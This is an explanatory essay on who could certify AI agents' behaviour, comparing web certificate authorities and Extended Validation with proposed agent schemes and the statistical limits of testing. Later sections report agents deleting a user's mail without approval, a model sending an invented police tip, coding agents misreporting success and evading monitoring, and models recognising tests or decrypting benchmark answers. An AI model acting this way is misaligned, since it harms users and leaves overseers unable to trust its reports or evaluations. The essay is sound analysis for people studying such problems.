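# Who Should Be Trusted to Certify That an AI Agent Behaves as Claimed

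## How web certificates work and why people want them for AI agents

A digital certificate is an electronic document that links a cryptographic key to an identity and is signed by an organisation that vouches for the link. Websites use certificates to prove who they are. When a browser opens a secure page, it receives the site's certificate and checks that the signature traces back to a certificate authority (CA), one of a limited set of companies and other bodies that browser makers trust. Users don't see this process unless something goes wrong.

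Researchers have proposed similar certificates for AI agents, programs that use AI models to carry out tasks for people, such as comparing prices and placing orders. An agent's certificate might only name the company that runs it. Under some proposals, someone would also vouch for how the agent behaves, for example that it deletes confidential data after use or never spends above a set limit. These statements are called behavioural claims, and certifying them is more unusual than certifying control of a web address.

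### One connection, step by step

Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, runs a free public service that looks up the numerical addresses for website names. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) shows the main fields of that service's certificate. Suppose a browser connects to the service under the name cloudflare-dns.com.

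The server first sends its certificate. The certificate names its subject (the party it is about), here Cloudflare, Inc., of San Francisco, and lists the domain names and IP addresses it covers, including cloudflare-dns.com. It also gives the issuer, the CA DigiCert, and a period of validity, from 2 January 2025 to 21 January 2026. The certificate contains a public key, which is paired with a private key that the holder keeps secret. The holder signs with the private key, and anyone who has the public key can check the signature but cannot forge one.

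Now the browser checks what it has received. The name has to match the one the user asked for, and the current date has to fall within the period of validity. The signature takes more work, because the part of DigiCert that signed is a subordinate CA, which needs someone to vouch for it in turn. Its own certificate carries the signature of a root CA, at the top of the chain. The root CA's certificate carries only the root CA's own signature, and that proves nothing, since anyone can sign a certificate for themselves. What settles the matter is that a copy of the root certificate is already on the user's device, in the root store, the list of CAs that the browser or operating system trusts by default. A root certificate on that list is a trust anchor: the browser accepts it without further proof. If the chain of signatures ends there, the certificate passes. (Many browsers also want proof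 that the certificate appears in public logs, where site owners can look for certificates they never requested.)

Certificates are public, so an impostor could send a perfect copy of Cloudflare's. The server therefore also has to prove that it holds the matching private key, which a copy of the certificate doesn't include. It does this by signing data from the current connection, and the browser checks the signature with the public key in the certificate.

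Before a CA issues a certificate, it has to verify that the applicant controls the web name. For example, it can give the applicant a long random value and then look for that value on the site, where a stranger could not have put it. The browser never sees this check, so it can't tell whether the CA was right to sign. The check covers only control of the name, which means a fraudulent shop can pass it without lying and receive an accurate certificate for its own web address.

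### Who takes part and who writes the rules

Besides the subject, the arrangement involves three parties. The certifier signs a statement for others to rely on, and on the web this is the CA. The relying party is whoever acts on the certificate, usually a person with a browser. The root programme is the team, with its rules, that decides for a browser or operating-system maker which CAs go into the root store. It is easy to overlook because it plays no visible part in the connection. Most relying parties have never heard of DigiCert and rely on it because the root programme made that choice for them.

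Root programmes do not all trust the same certificate authorities (CAs). In September 2025, as Cloudflare noted, Microsoft's root store included Fina, a Croatian CA, but the default stores of Apple, Android, Mozilla and Chrome did not. A certificate from Fina could therefore be accepted on one device and rejected on another.

The common rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary organisation of CAs and makers of browsers and similar software. Its Baseline Requirements cover how a CA must check applicants, what audits it must undergo and when it must withdraw a certificate. The Forum adopted the first version in November 2011 and has revised it about a hundred times since. Since March 2026, the requirements have limited the life of a website certificate to 200 days.

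The CA/Browser Forum cannot compel anyone to follow its rules. Its *Latest Baseline Requirements* open by saying that the rules are not mandatory for CAs until software makers adopt and enforce them. The rules therefore get their force from a root programme's power to drop a CA, since a CA outside the main root stores has little to sell to an ordinary website. The same opening passage calls the requirements "necessary (but not sufficient)", and a root programme can ask for more.

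### Agents and agent instances

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, January 2025), the proposal that frames the subject for AI agents, defines them as AI systems that can plan and carry out interactions in open-ended environments, such as phone calls and online purchases. Unlike a chatbot, which deals only with its user, an agent deals directly with outside parties such as a flight booking site. It can also work from vague instructions, while ordinary software needs exact ones. An agent consists of a machine-learning model, now usually a language model, and supporting software for functions such as memory. It acts by sending commands to tools, such as an online weather forecast service.

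Two people can use the same agent product and end up with agents that should be treated quite differently. One gives the agent a company credit card and lets it run overnight, while the other has it draft emails and approves each one before it goes out. Chan and colleagues therefore use the term "agent instance" for one running copy of an agent, set up for a particular user, with its own history, tools and memory. They compare it to a process in an operating system, since a computer can run many processes from a single program. A shop or another agent deals with a particular instance, even though an instance is an abstraction and a data centre may handle requests from several of them on the same chip at once.

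The analogy with the web is imperfect because a website has a stable name to which a CA can attach a key, while an agent instance may exist for a few minutes and its memory changes as it works.

### Certification for agents

Much of the research on safe agents focuses on changing the agent, for instance by training it to follow its user's instructions more closely. Chan and colleagues think this is useful but insufficient once agents from many sources deal with one another, so they also propose shared systems outside the agents. They compare this to road traffic, where driver training helps but a country still needs traffic lights and speed cameras. Certification is one of these outside systems, and it is easily confused with two others, identity binding and agent IDs.

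Identity binding links an agent, or its actions, to a person or company that can answer for it. Somebody first authenticates the person or company and then ties that identity to the agent, much as number plates and registries tie cars to drivers. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and release it only when, for example, an injured party takes legal action. An agent ID is a unique identifier for an instance of an agent, like the tail number on an aircraft, and can also hold other information, including the bound identity and any certificates. Certification provides assurance about how the agent operates, what properties it has, and how it behaves. An agent with a well-documented owner and a unique ID could still mishandle other people's data.

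Chan and colleagues use "certification infrastructure" for the tools that make, verify and revoke certificates. To verify a certificate, a relying party needs a way to check that its claims are true and that it belongs to the agent they are interacting with. For a website, proof that the server holds the private key shows that the certificate belongs to it. The same proof establishes less for an agent, because the operator could replace the model or rewrite its instructions and keep using the same key.

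They give varied examples of what a certificate could include. It could list the tools an agent can use. It could state how much autonomy the agent is permitted, on the theory that regular human review makes an agent more trustworthy. They add that review does not necessarily have this effect, citing studies of how people supervise machines. A certificate could also describe how the agent handles sensitive information, for instance by following a protocol that deletes it from memory after use.

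The remaining example is capability, including the effect of any changes people make to the agent after its model is trained. Weaker agents may be more vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material the agent reads, so a cautious user might want an agent to deal only with agents no stronger than itself.

Some of these claims would be much easier to verify than others. An operator could show a certifier which tools an agent has. But a certifier would probably have to analyse logs of a modified agent's behaviour to establish what it can do, and Chan and colleagues consider how to do this without exposing private data an open problem.

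The paper briefly compares certificates for agents to website certificates, which provide visitors with claims about who owns a domain. An agent's certificate would likewise provide claims about the agent to whoever deals with it. Chan and colleagues also suggest that a certification system could warn others away from agents that lack certain safeguards, just as browsers flag sites without a secure connection. If enough shops and other agents heeded the warnings, developers would have a commercial reason to add the safeguards.

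This idea is attractive, but web certificates depend heavily on browser makers. A handful of companies decide what nearly every web user sees when a certificate fails. It is not clear who, if anyone, will play that role between agents and the businesses they deal with.

Not every transaction needs a certificate. Someone who commissions code from an agent can test the code without knowing how reliable the agent is in general. Chan and colleagues expect demand to be strongest where mistakes have serious consequences or the law already sets quality standards, as in high-stakes negotiations, government and health care.

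They are cautious about how much a certificate should promise. They argue that, at a minimum, it should contain only claims about things people can feasibly know given the state of the science, and that it may be difficult to say anything useful about whether an agent will ever break a safety rule. A certificate that claimed more than the evidence supports would give relying parties a false sense of security. They also worry that certifiers could be incompetent or captured by the firms they certify, and they cite TRUSTe, a company that issued privacy seals to websites, as a warning.

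They leave much of the practical design open. They do not settle whether the agent's user, the company that deploys it, outside auditors or someone else should make each claim. They ask how anyone could verify the claims, and when a certifier should revoke a certificate, since a claim about future behaviour may go out of date the longer the agent runs. They also ask what oversight or transparency rules certifiers should face, and what recourse there should be when a certificate contains a mistake. The web's CAs and root programmes have had to answer most of these questions, some only after serious failures, but for a claim that is much easier to check.

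### Why the question is pressing

When the paper appeared, its leading example of an agent was OpenAI's Operator, which could compare and buy products in a web browser. By late 2026, there was a public record of agents doing things nobody had asked for.

In February 2026 the open-source agent OpenClaw began deleting emails from the account of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, who had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the same workflow had worked properly for weeks on a smaller test inbox, and the instruction to wait appears to have dropped out of the model's working memory because of the volume of real mail. An evaluator, meaning a body that tests agents and produces the evidence for a certificate, could therefore have watched the agent on the test inbox for weeks and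 passed it in good faith. SmarterArticles also describes an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, who ran thousands of tests and found that the agent went beyond what its user had authorised in 19.2 per cent of them.

A less clear-cut case came to light the same month. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented witness tip about an unsolved murder while performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. It is therefore debatable whether the model disobeyed, and a certificate that it follows its instructions might have been accurate without helping the police. Identity binding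 would have helped them more, because the model left the name and contact fields blank, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), and the department learned the source of the tip only when Anthropic contacted it in October.

The two cases call for different assurances, probably from different people. Yue needed evidence that an agent would keep following an instruction under real conditions, which would have required testing. The police needed to know whose software was writing to them, which can be checked against records. A body good at checking company registrations may not know how to test an agent, and the developer who knows the agent best has an interest in a favourable result. The question is therefore which bodies should be trusted to certify which claims about an agent, and on what conditions.

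## What a certificate can claim about an agent

### Five kinds of claim

Imagine a company, Northgate, whose AI agent buys office equipment for small firms. The agent compares prices, picks a shop and pays with the customer's card. The customer and the shop might each want to know several things about the agent before dealing with it, and a certificate could contain a claim about any of these.

An identity claim ties a key to a person or company. A composition claim lists the agent's model weights (the numbers that training produced), instructions and tools. A permission claim states what somebody has authorised the agent to do. A test result records what happened when an evaluator tested the agent, including the method and date. A behavioural claim is about what the agent will or will not do from now on.

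| Kind of claim | Northgate's purchasing agent | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | This key belongs to Northgate. | Somebody else controls the key. |
| Composition | The agent runs these model weights, with these instructions and these tools. | Any of them differs from the list. |
| Permission | The agent may spend up to 500 dollars on an order. | Whoever sets the limit chose a different one. |
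| Test result | The agent leaked payment data in 0 of 30,000 test purchases, under a named protocol, on 1 October 2026. | The evaluator miscounted or departed from the protocol. |
| Behaviour | The agent will not leak payment data. | The agent leaks payment data once. |

If the agent leaks a card number next week, the behavioural claim is false, but the other four can still be true. The key still belongs to Northgate, the software and the spending limit are unchanged, and the October tests came out as reported. A customer who relied on the certificate can complain of a false statement only if the certifier signed the behavioural claim.

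A claim about permission is slightly unusual because it records a decision. If Northgate sets the limit at 500 dollars, the limit is still 500 when the agent tries to spend 600. The claim becomes useful when someone other than the agent enforces the limit. A payment processor that refuses orders above 500 dollars protects the customer without anyone having to predict what the agent will do. Leaks are harder to block from outside because the agent needs the card number to pay and could pass it on in many ways.

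Readers of certificates tend to mistake one kind of claim for another, usually for a claim about behaviour. They read "may spend up to 500 dollars" as "will not spend more than 500 dollars". They treat an identity claim as evidence of good character, because they assume that a company willing to give its name will behave well. There is some truth in this, since a named company can be sued. They also expect a known model to behave in known ways, although the same model with the same instructions may act differently when it reads something new on a web page.

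A test result is especially easy to mistake for a claim about future behaviour, because it is relevant evidence. A shop that reads "leaked nothing in 30,000 test purchases" as "will not leak" is assuming that the test purchases resemble real ones, including those where a dishonest seller tries to trick the agent, and that Northgate has changed nothing important since October. Even if both assumptions hold, a clean record over a finite number of tests only limits how often the agent is likely to fail. OpenClaw behaved well for weeks on Summer Yue's small test inbox, and that result was accurate, but the agent still deleted her real mail.

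The format of a certificate can make this worse. An evaluator may write a careful sentence that gives the protocol and date, but certificates have short fields, and a shop's software probably needs a yes or a no. Once the sentence is shortened to "tested for leaks: yes", a reader can hardly tell it from a promise that the agent won't leak.

### Web certificates and dishonest websites

Ordinary web certificates contain only a narrow identity claim, which a criminal's website can also satisfy. Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that issues certificates automatically and for free, opened to the public in December 2015. The next month, Virus Bulletin's *Let's Encrypt certificate used in malversiting* (2016) relayed a report from the security firm Trend Micro that attackers had used a Let's Encrypt certificate in a malicious advertising campaign, where encryption made the advertisements harder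 to detect.

Phishing sites, which imitate real ones to collect passwords and card numbers, soon obtained certificates in large numbers. In 2017, Vincent Lynch of The SSL Store estimated from a sample of 1,000 domains that 96.7 per cent of the Let's Encrypt certificates containing the word "PayPal", or about 14,766, had gone to phishing sites (Slashdot, *Over 14K 'Let's Encrypt' SSL Certificates Issued To PayPal Phishing Sites*). All other CAs together had issued 461 such certificates to phishing sites. Some of them refused applications with words like "PayPal" in the name, and they also charged for certificates.

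Let's Encrypt had anticipated this and decided that policing websites was mostly not a CA's job. Its executive director, Josh Aas, gave several reasons in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* (2015). A CA sees little of a site's content, while Google and Microsoft scan the web constantly. A site can change much faster than a CA can issue and revoke certificates, and often only one page is malicious. Visitors also learn very little when a CA refuses a certificate, because they see only that the lock icon is missing, whereas a browser can display an explicit warning.

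Aas also argued that attackers can try one CA after another, so the protection is only as good as the most careless CA that browsers accept. He added that once almost every site needs a certificate to function, a CA that refuses one is close to deciding who may publish on the web, and its mistakes become very harmful.

Others worried that a valid certificate makes a phishing site look legitimate. Aas acknowledged that many people were uneasy about CAs giving up these checks altogether, so Let's Encrypt at first refused to issue certificates to sites on Google's list of dangerous sites. It stopped in January 2019.

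I think these arguments hold up well for the web, but they transfer unevenly to agents.

A certifier could require access to an agent's logs, which would tell it much more about the agent than a CA can learn about a website. But if shops accept twenty certifiers, Northgate can apply to the most lenient, just as a website can choose the most lenient CA. A certifier's power as a gatekeeper depends on how many shops turn away agents without a certificate.

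### Extended Validation

From 2007, some CAs also sold Extended Validation (EV) certificates, for which they checked the organisation behind a site as well as control of its web name. The Register's *Google to bury indicator for Extended Validation certs in Chrome* (2019) explains that the applicant must be a genuine legal entity, and that a business must have a physical existence and a business presence. Site owners paid extra and waited days or weeks. In return, browsers displayed the company's name next to the web address, often in green.

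This was still an identity claim. The CA/Browser Forum's *EV Guidelines 2.0.4*, in force since August 2026, expressly disclaim any assurance about the subject's behaviour, including that the company obeys the law, deals honestly, is doing business or is "safe" to deal with. Yet they also list helping to "establish the legitimacy of a business" and fighting phishing among the certificates' secondary purposes. The product somewhat encouraged visitors to mistake the green name for a seal of approval.

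Even the identity claim was less helpful than it looked. The researcher Ian Carroll registered a company in Kentucky called "Stripe, Inc", the same name as the payment processor incorporated in Delaware. Comodo, a large CA, then issued him an EV certificate for the Kentucky company. This took less than an hour and cost about $177, according to Carroll's account, quoted in Bram.us' *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2018). CyberScoop noted that Safari on iPhones replaced the web address with the certificate's company name, so a visitor would have had almost no way to tell the two companies' sites apart.

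Everything in the certificate was true. Sectigo's *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate* confirms that Comodo revoked it in March 2018, but by April another certificate authority (CA) had issued one for the same Kentucky company. On Mozilla's CA policy mailing list, Matthew Hardeman (2018) called this "technically not a mis-issuance" and therefore a serious problem for the argument in favor of extended validation (EV) certificates.

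DigiCert's *Certificate Lifecycle Management* (2018) describes a partial remedy. DigiCert compared each EV application with the certificates it had already issued and contacted the existing holder if a different account wanted the same company name. It admitted that the process was not well defined. But a CA would have to decide which of two lawful companies the public has in mind, and it can't determine that from any company register.

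Even a perfectly clear name would have helped only people who looked at it. In *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks*, Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2007) asked 27 people to classify 12 websites as legitimate or fraudulent. Extended validation did not help them spot fake browser windows or lookalike web addresses.

That study was small, but a far larger one on live users had a similar result. In *The Web's Identity Crisis*, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) describe hiding the EV display from 1 per cent of the people using Chrome's standard release for two weeks in January 2019, and comparing them with another 1 per cent who still saw it. Each group contained millions of installations. Both groups submitted forms at practically the same rate, about 43 for every 100 page visits, and people without the display were no less willing to let the browser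 fill in their card details. If people relied on the display, its absence should have made them warier.

Thompson and colleagues, who all worked at Google, also tested a version of Carroll's trick. They showed about 1,240 people in the United States and Britain a login page for PayPal or HSBC, and for some of them changed the country code beside the company's name to that of Mexico, Russia or Brazil. No more than 8 per cent in any group remarked on the odd code, and it did not significantly affect how comfortable people felt about logging in. The field experiment covered only sites that looked right in every other way, so a missing company name might still have prompted somebody to check an obviously wrong address.

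Safari stopped showing the company name in 2018. In 2019, Chrome 77 moved it to a panel that opens when the user clicks the lock. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, cited the user research, though it conceded that no single study was conclusive. It added that the display took up space and could show confusing names. Mozilla planned the same change for Firefox 70, due that October. Wayne Thayer announced the plan in *Intent to Ship* (2019), where he pointed to the Stripe demonstration and said that 18 months had passed without a fix.

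Some readers objected to the announcement. Jakob Bohm, an executive at a software company, argued that browsers had shown too few of the certified company's details, and that a bank's customers would now be even less likely to notice an impostor. Peter Gutmann replied that this was how EV worked in theory, and that a decade of data showed no benefit except to the CAs' finances. The user studies support Gutmann, at least when a person is reading the certificate details.

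The failure of attention need not recur with agents, because a shop's server can compare a company's registration number with the one on file every time. The Stripe problem will still arise wherever the software, or the person who sets it up, relies on the company's name alone.

### What the present agent schemes check

The Agent Name Service is the scheme most like the web's. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) proposes a directory where agents can look one another up. Northgate would send its agent's details and public key to a registration authority, which checks the company's legal identity and whether the details meet the registry's policies. If the application passes, a CA signs a certificate that ties the key to the agent's name and organisation. How far a relying party can trust the certificate therefore depends on the CA and on what the registry's policies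 require.

This is mainly an identity claim, but an agent's name in the directory also includes its function and can end with a label that the provider chooses. In one of the paper's examples, a document translator's name ends in "hipaa", the acronym of an American health privacy law. A hospital could easily read that as a promise about patient records.

*Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) objects that a web certificate proves who owns a domain but nothing about an agent's code or behaviour. It proposes AgentFacts, part of a project called NANDA, a signed document for each agent that can hold many more kinds of claim, including its network addresses, capabilities and evaluations. Companies, consortiums or certification authorities would sign the claims, so that agents could not simply advertise themselves. A signature shows who made a claim and that nobody has altered it since.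 It does not show whether the signer tested the agent or only read a questionnaire, so anyone relying on the claim has to trust the signer.

Raza Sharif of the company CyberSecAI has published two further schemes as Internet-Drafts, the working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and it expires after six months unless somebody updates or replaces it. Such a draft is not a standard, and publication does not mean that the IETF has endorsed it.

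*X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) adds fields for agents to the usual certificate format, including a trust level from L0 to L4. An L0 agent ("unknown") should only read and monitor. L1 ("registered") adds searching and summarising, and L2 ("verified") adds sending messages and changing records. L3 ("trusted") covers purchases and payments. L4 ("critical") covers deletions and large payments, which also need a person's approval.

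Northgate's agent would need L3. "Trusted" here means that the owner has authorised the agent to handle money, not that the agent has earned trust, so the level is a claim about permission. Even the "additional verification" for L2 covers matters such as sanctions lists and the owner's identity, and the draft leaves the choice of checks open.

Any CA could sign these certificates. It must first confirm that the request comes from an authorised platform (the software that manages the agent) acting for the named owner, and that the owner controls the web domain in the agent's identifier. It should also check the organisation, for instance by the EV procedure. It has to check that the names of the listed capabilities have the right format, but not whether the capabilities make sense for the agent. "Pay" is an acceptable entry, but the profile has no field for an amount, and so no obvious place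 for Northgate's 500-dollar limit.

The other draft, *Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)* (Sharif, 2026), does have such a field, and requires relying parties such as payment processors to enforce the limit themselves. It replaces the five levels with a trust score from 0 to 100. The agent's own operator runs the CA that calculates the score and signs the certificate. The CA awards up to 30 points for the strength of the technical evidence about the agent, 20 for the organisation's reputation, 15 for the origin of the model, 15 for evidence about the code and 20 for past performance. A new agent with no history can thus start with 80 points, just enough for the top tier and its access to financial operations.

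After that, the businesses that deal with the agent report back. A successful operation adds at most 2 points, and a policy violation subtracts between 10 and 25. The score also falls by a set amount each hour without good reports. Sharif compares the result to a credit score. The score provides some evidence of the agent's conduct, but only of what somebody noticed. If Northgate's agent completes a purchase and also sends the card number to a stranger, the shop sees a normal sale and reports a success.

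The draft also has a misleadingly named "behavioural attestation" field, which covers the capabilities the operator has declared for the agent. The operator can fill it in with no outside check. The field can instead record that the CA or an independent auditor verified those capabilities, but the draft prescribes no particular test. A shop that wanted test results would need a separate programme such as AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. Sharif puts prompt injection and other model weaknesses outside the scheme's scope.

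*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, November 2026) describes a scheme that focuses on composition. Each organisation runs its own certificate authority (CA), which may vouch only for that organisation's agents, and groups of organisations agree to accept one another's CAs. The certificate gives the agent's identifier, organisation and role but no trust level, because Nguyen and Husain include only fields that one of their checks uses.

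Most of the checking happens when a request arrives, after the certificate is signed. Northgate's CA would also sign a record of the approved model, the approved tools and a hash of the instructions (a short code that changes if the text changes). In a composition check, the shop would compare this record with a report of what the agent is running now. In a simulation with 14 kinds of attack and five models, the full set of checks raised the share of attacks stopped from 43 to 84 per cent. Every attempt to secretly swap the model succeeded without the composition check and failed with it.

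The simulation ran these comparisons inside a single program, so it doesn't show how Northgate would prove to an outsider which model it is running. Northgate also does the approving, so if the approved instructions leave the agent careless with card numbers, the agent will still pass the composition check every time. The check doesn't defend against prompt injection either, which Nguyen and Husain treat as a separate problem.

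## Whether behaviour can be verified the way identity can

Most of these schemes check who runs an agent, what it consists of or what it is allowed to do. Northgate's customers also want to know that the agent won't leak their card numbers. Whether anyone could certify that depends on what makes the web's identity checks work and how much of it applies to behaviour.

### How a CA checks control of a web name

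Before a CA issues a certificate for Northgate's website, it asks Northgate to publish a random value and then checks that the value is there. This procedure is called domain validation. According to *Multi-Perspective Validation Improves Domain Validation Security* (Aas, McCarney and Shoemaker, 2020), the value typically goes at a particular path on the site or in an entry in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that translates web names into network addresses.

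Domain validation rests on four premises that nearly always hold on the web. The claim is only about who controls the name today. A single check settles it, because the value is either there or missing. Nobody can pass the check if the claim is false, since a stranger can't write to Northgate's site. The result stays true until something noticeable happens, such as the sale of the name or the end of its registration.

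Even so, people have passed the check for names they did not control. Network operators use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which internet addresses they can reach, and a dishonest operator can announce someone else's addresses. An attacker announces the addresses of the victim's site, then requests a certificate in the victim's name. When the CA checks the site for its random value, the request goes to the attacker's server, where the attacker has already placed the value.

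Researchers at Princeton University demonstrated the attack in a controlled environment, according to the Open Technology Fund, which supported their work. Cloudflare reports that the researchers obtained certificates for names they did not own from all top five CAs, including Let's Encrypt, GoDaddy and Symantec. Such attacks are rare, but SwissSign, a Swiss CA, links one to the theft of millions of dollars in cryptocurrency.

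The remedy is to look for the value from several places. A false route often misleads only part of the internet, so a CA that checks from distant networks will probably reach the real site from some of them and find the value missing. Let's Encrypt adopted this method in February 2020 and has since used it for more than half a billion certificates, according to *Experiences Deploying Multi-Vantage-Point Domain Validation*. The CA/Browser Forum then required all CAs to adopt it in phases, as Sectigo's *Open MPIC* describes.

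An attacker can still succeed if their false route reaches nearly all the locations from which a certificate authority (CA) checks control of a domain. But CAs could make domain validation more reliable without changing what a certificate means, because the question of whether an applicant controls a domain already had a definite answer.

### A claim about every future input

The claim "The agent will not leak payment data" covers every web page the agent will ever read, including pages that nobody has written yet, so a certifier cannot look up the answer today the way a certificate authority looks up a random value. A certifier might instead hope to analyse the agent's software to work out what it would do with any input.

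People sometimes cite Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, as proof that an AI agent's behaviour cannot be verified. The theorem is about what programs compute, meaning which outputs they give for which inputs, not how they are written. A property of this kind is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that, for any such property, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. In symbols, let φₑ be the partial function that program e computes, and let P be a set of partial computable functions. Unless P is empty or contains all of them, the set {e : φₑ ∈ P} is undecidable.

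The proof uses the halting problem. If there were a checker that could tell leaky programs from safe ones, it could be used to find out whether any program Q finishes. We would write a new program that runs Q and then, if Q finishes, prints a card number. The new program leaks exactly when Q finishes, so checking it for leaks would determine whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

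The theorem applies to a method that must handle every possible program, but a certifier only has to judge the ones applicants submit, and it can refuse any it can't analyse. Programmers have proved important properties of many particular programs, including whole operating-system kernels.

The theorem also does not apply to a system with a fixed limit on its input and running time. Such a system has finitely many possible inputs, so a certifier could in principle try them all, but it would never finish. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000 different prompts of just 1,000 tokens.

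So the obstacle is the number of inputs rather than the theorem. There are too many to check exhaustively, and nobody knows a shorter way to prove much about the behaviour of a large language model. A proof would also need an exact definition of a leak. Sending a card number to the payment processor is the agent's job and sending it to a stranger is a leak, but reading out the last four digits to a shop's customer-service line could be either, depending on who is really at the other end.

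### What a clean test record is worth

Even if nobody can prove the claim, an evaluator can still test it. Northgate's certificate, for example, records no leaks in 30,000 test purchases.

Suppose the agent leaks with the same probability p in every purchase, independently of the others. The chance of n purchases without a leak is then (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a long clean record would be a remarkable stroke of luck. The evaluator can therefore reject every value of p that would have made the record less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value left over satisfies

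(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, means that after n independent trials with no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

An evaluator needs about 30,000 clean trials to get the bound down to 1 in 10,000. At that rate, an agent that handles a million purchases a day could still leak 100 card numbers a day. The true number might be zero, but the evaluator can't tell from these trials. If the agent leaks once during testing, the evaluator needs about 47,000 trials in total to support the same bound. A new version of the agent may require a new set of trials, which somebody has to pay for.

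Catching a bad agent takes far fewer tests than showing that an agent is reliable. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent of the sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2 per cent. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one of them. If Northgate's agent leaked card numbers in 2 per cent of purchases, 150 realistic test purchases would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing the problem. Testing can therefore keep many poor agents off the market, even though it can't establish that the rest are as reliable as customers might assume.

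Aviation engineers faced the same problem before AI agents existed. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered flight-control software that must fail less than once in a billion hours. That is about 114,000 years, too long to test a system before it enters service. They also showed that if an evaluator knows almost nothing else about a system, a period without failures supports only about an even chance that the next period of the same length will also be free of failures. Evidence that the developers worked carefully helps, but in their view not nearly enough to close the gap between what testing can show and the reliability required. An online shop doesn't need aircraft-grade reliability from a purchasing agent, but the gap may still matter for agents that move large sums or run in millions of copies.

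All of this assumes that the test purchases resemble the real ones. That is often reasonable for ordinary software failures, because an evaluator can sample typical customers and shops, and rare failures will occur in the tests about as often as in use.

Dishonest sellers don't cause failures at random. A seller who discovers a paragraph that makes the agent reveal card numbers will put it on every page. That paragraph might have had almost no chance of appearing in the 30,000 test purchases, yet the agent may fail every time it reads it. The failures aren't independent either, because all copies of the agent run the same model and are probably vulnerable to the same trick. It is well worth hiring people to attack the agent during testing, but the 30,000 trials then measure how well it resists those people, and the rule of three doesn't limit how often a cleverer attacker could succeed later.

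### Agents that recognise tests

An AI agent might detect that it is being tested and act differently from usual, so it could pass even though the claim about its ordinary behaviour is false. A certificate authority's check of a website doesn't have this problem, because the website can't detect the check and acquire control of its domain name just for that moment.

Models are fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions designed to find out whether they could tell which was which. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. These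 scores measure only the ability to recognise tests, and a model with that ability could still behave the same way everywhere.

A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it has noticed a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that a model's failure to mention a test is not evidence that it is unaware of it. Some researchers therefore look at a model's internal activity. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Anthropic that found internal signs of test recognition in about 26 per cent of problems from a well-known coding benchmark and 16 per cent of cases in a test of destructive coding, but in less than 1 per cent of real conversations.

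In at least one case, a model's recognition of the test clearly spoiled the result. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of how well models find obscure information on the web. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. A certificate based on its score on those questions would have overstated its search ability.

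The evidence on honesty and safety is more mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut, which the model took in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure dropped to 7 per cent. The same line lowered the figure for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. Peralice calls the work very tentative, as it took a couple of days and used one artificial task. If the effect is real, an evaluator whose tests are recognisable as tests could report a cheating rate about a fifth of the true one.

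Anthropic's own figures for the closely related Claude Mythos 5.2 leave the size of the problem unclear. Cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that in 43 per cent of the company's automated audit transcripts, a judge linked signs of test awareness inside the model to a specific choice it made. The share was 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But the company gave little or no estimate of whether awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

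Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in OpenAI's agent safety tests and in comparable real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved performance in opposite directions. Some models seem to have misread what the evaluators wanted and acted on that misreading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also cites experiments in which researchers artificially changed a model's awareness of being tested. The size and direction of the effects varied between models.

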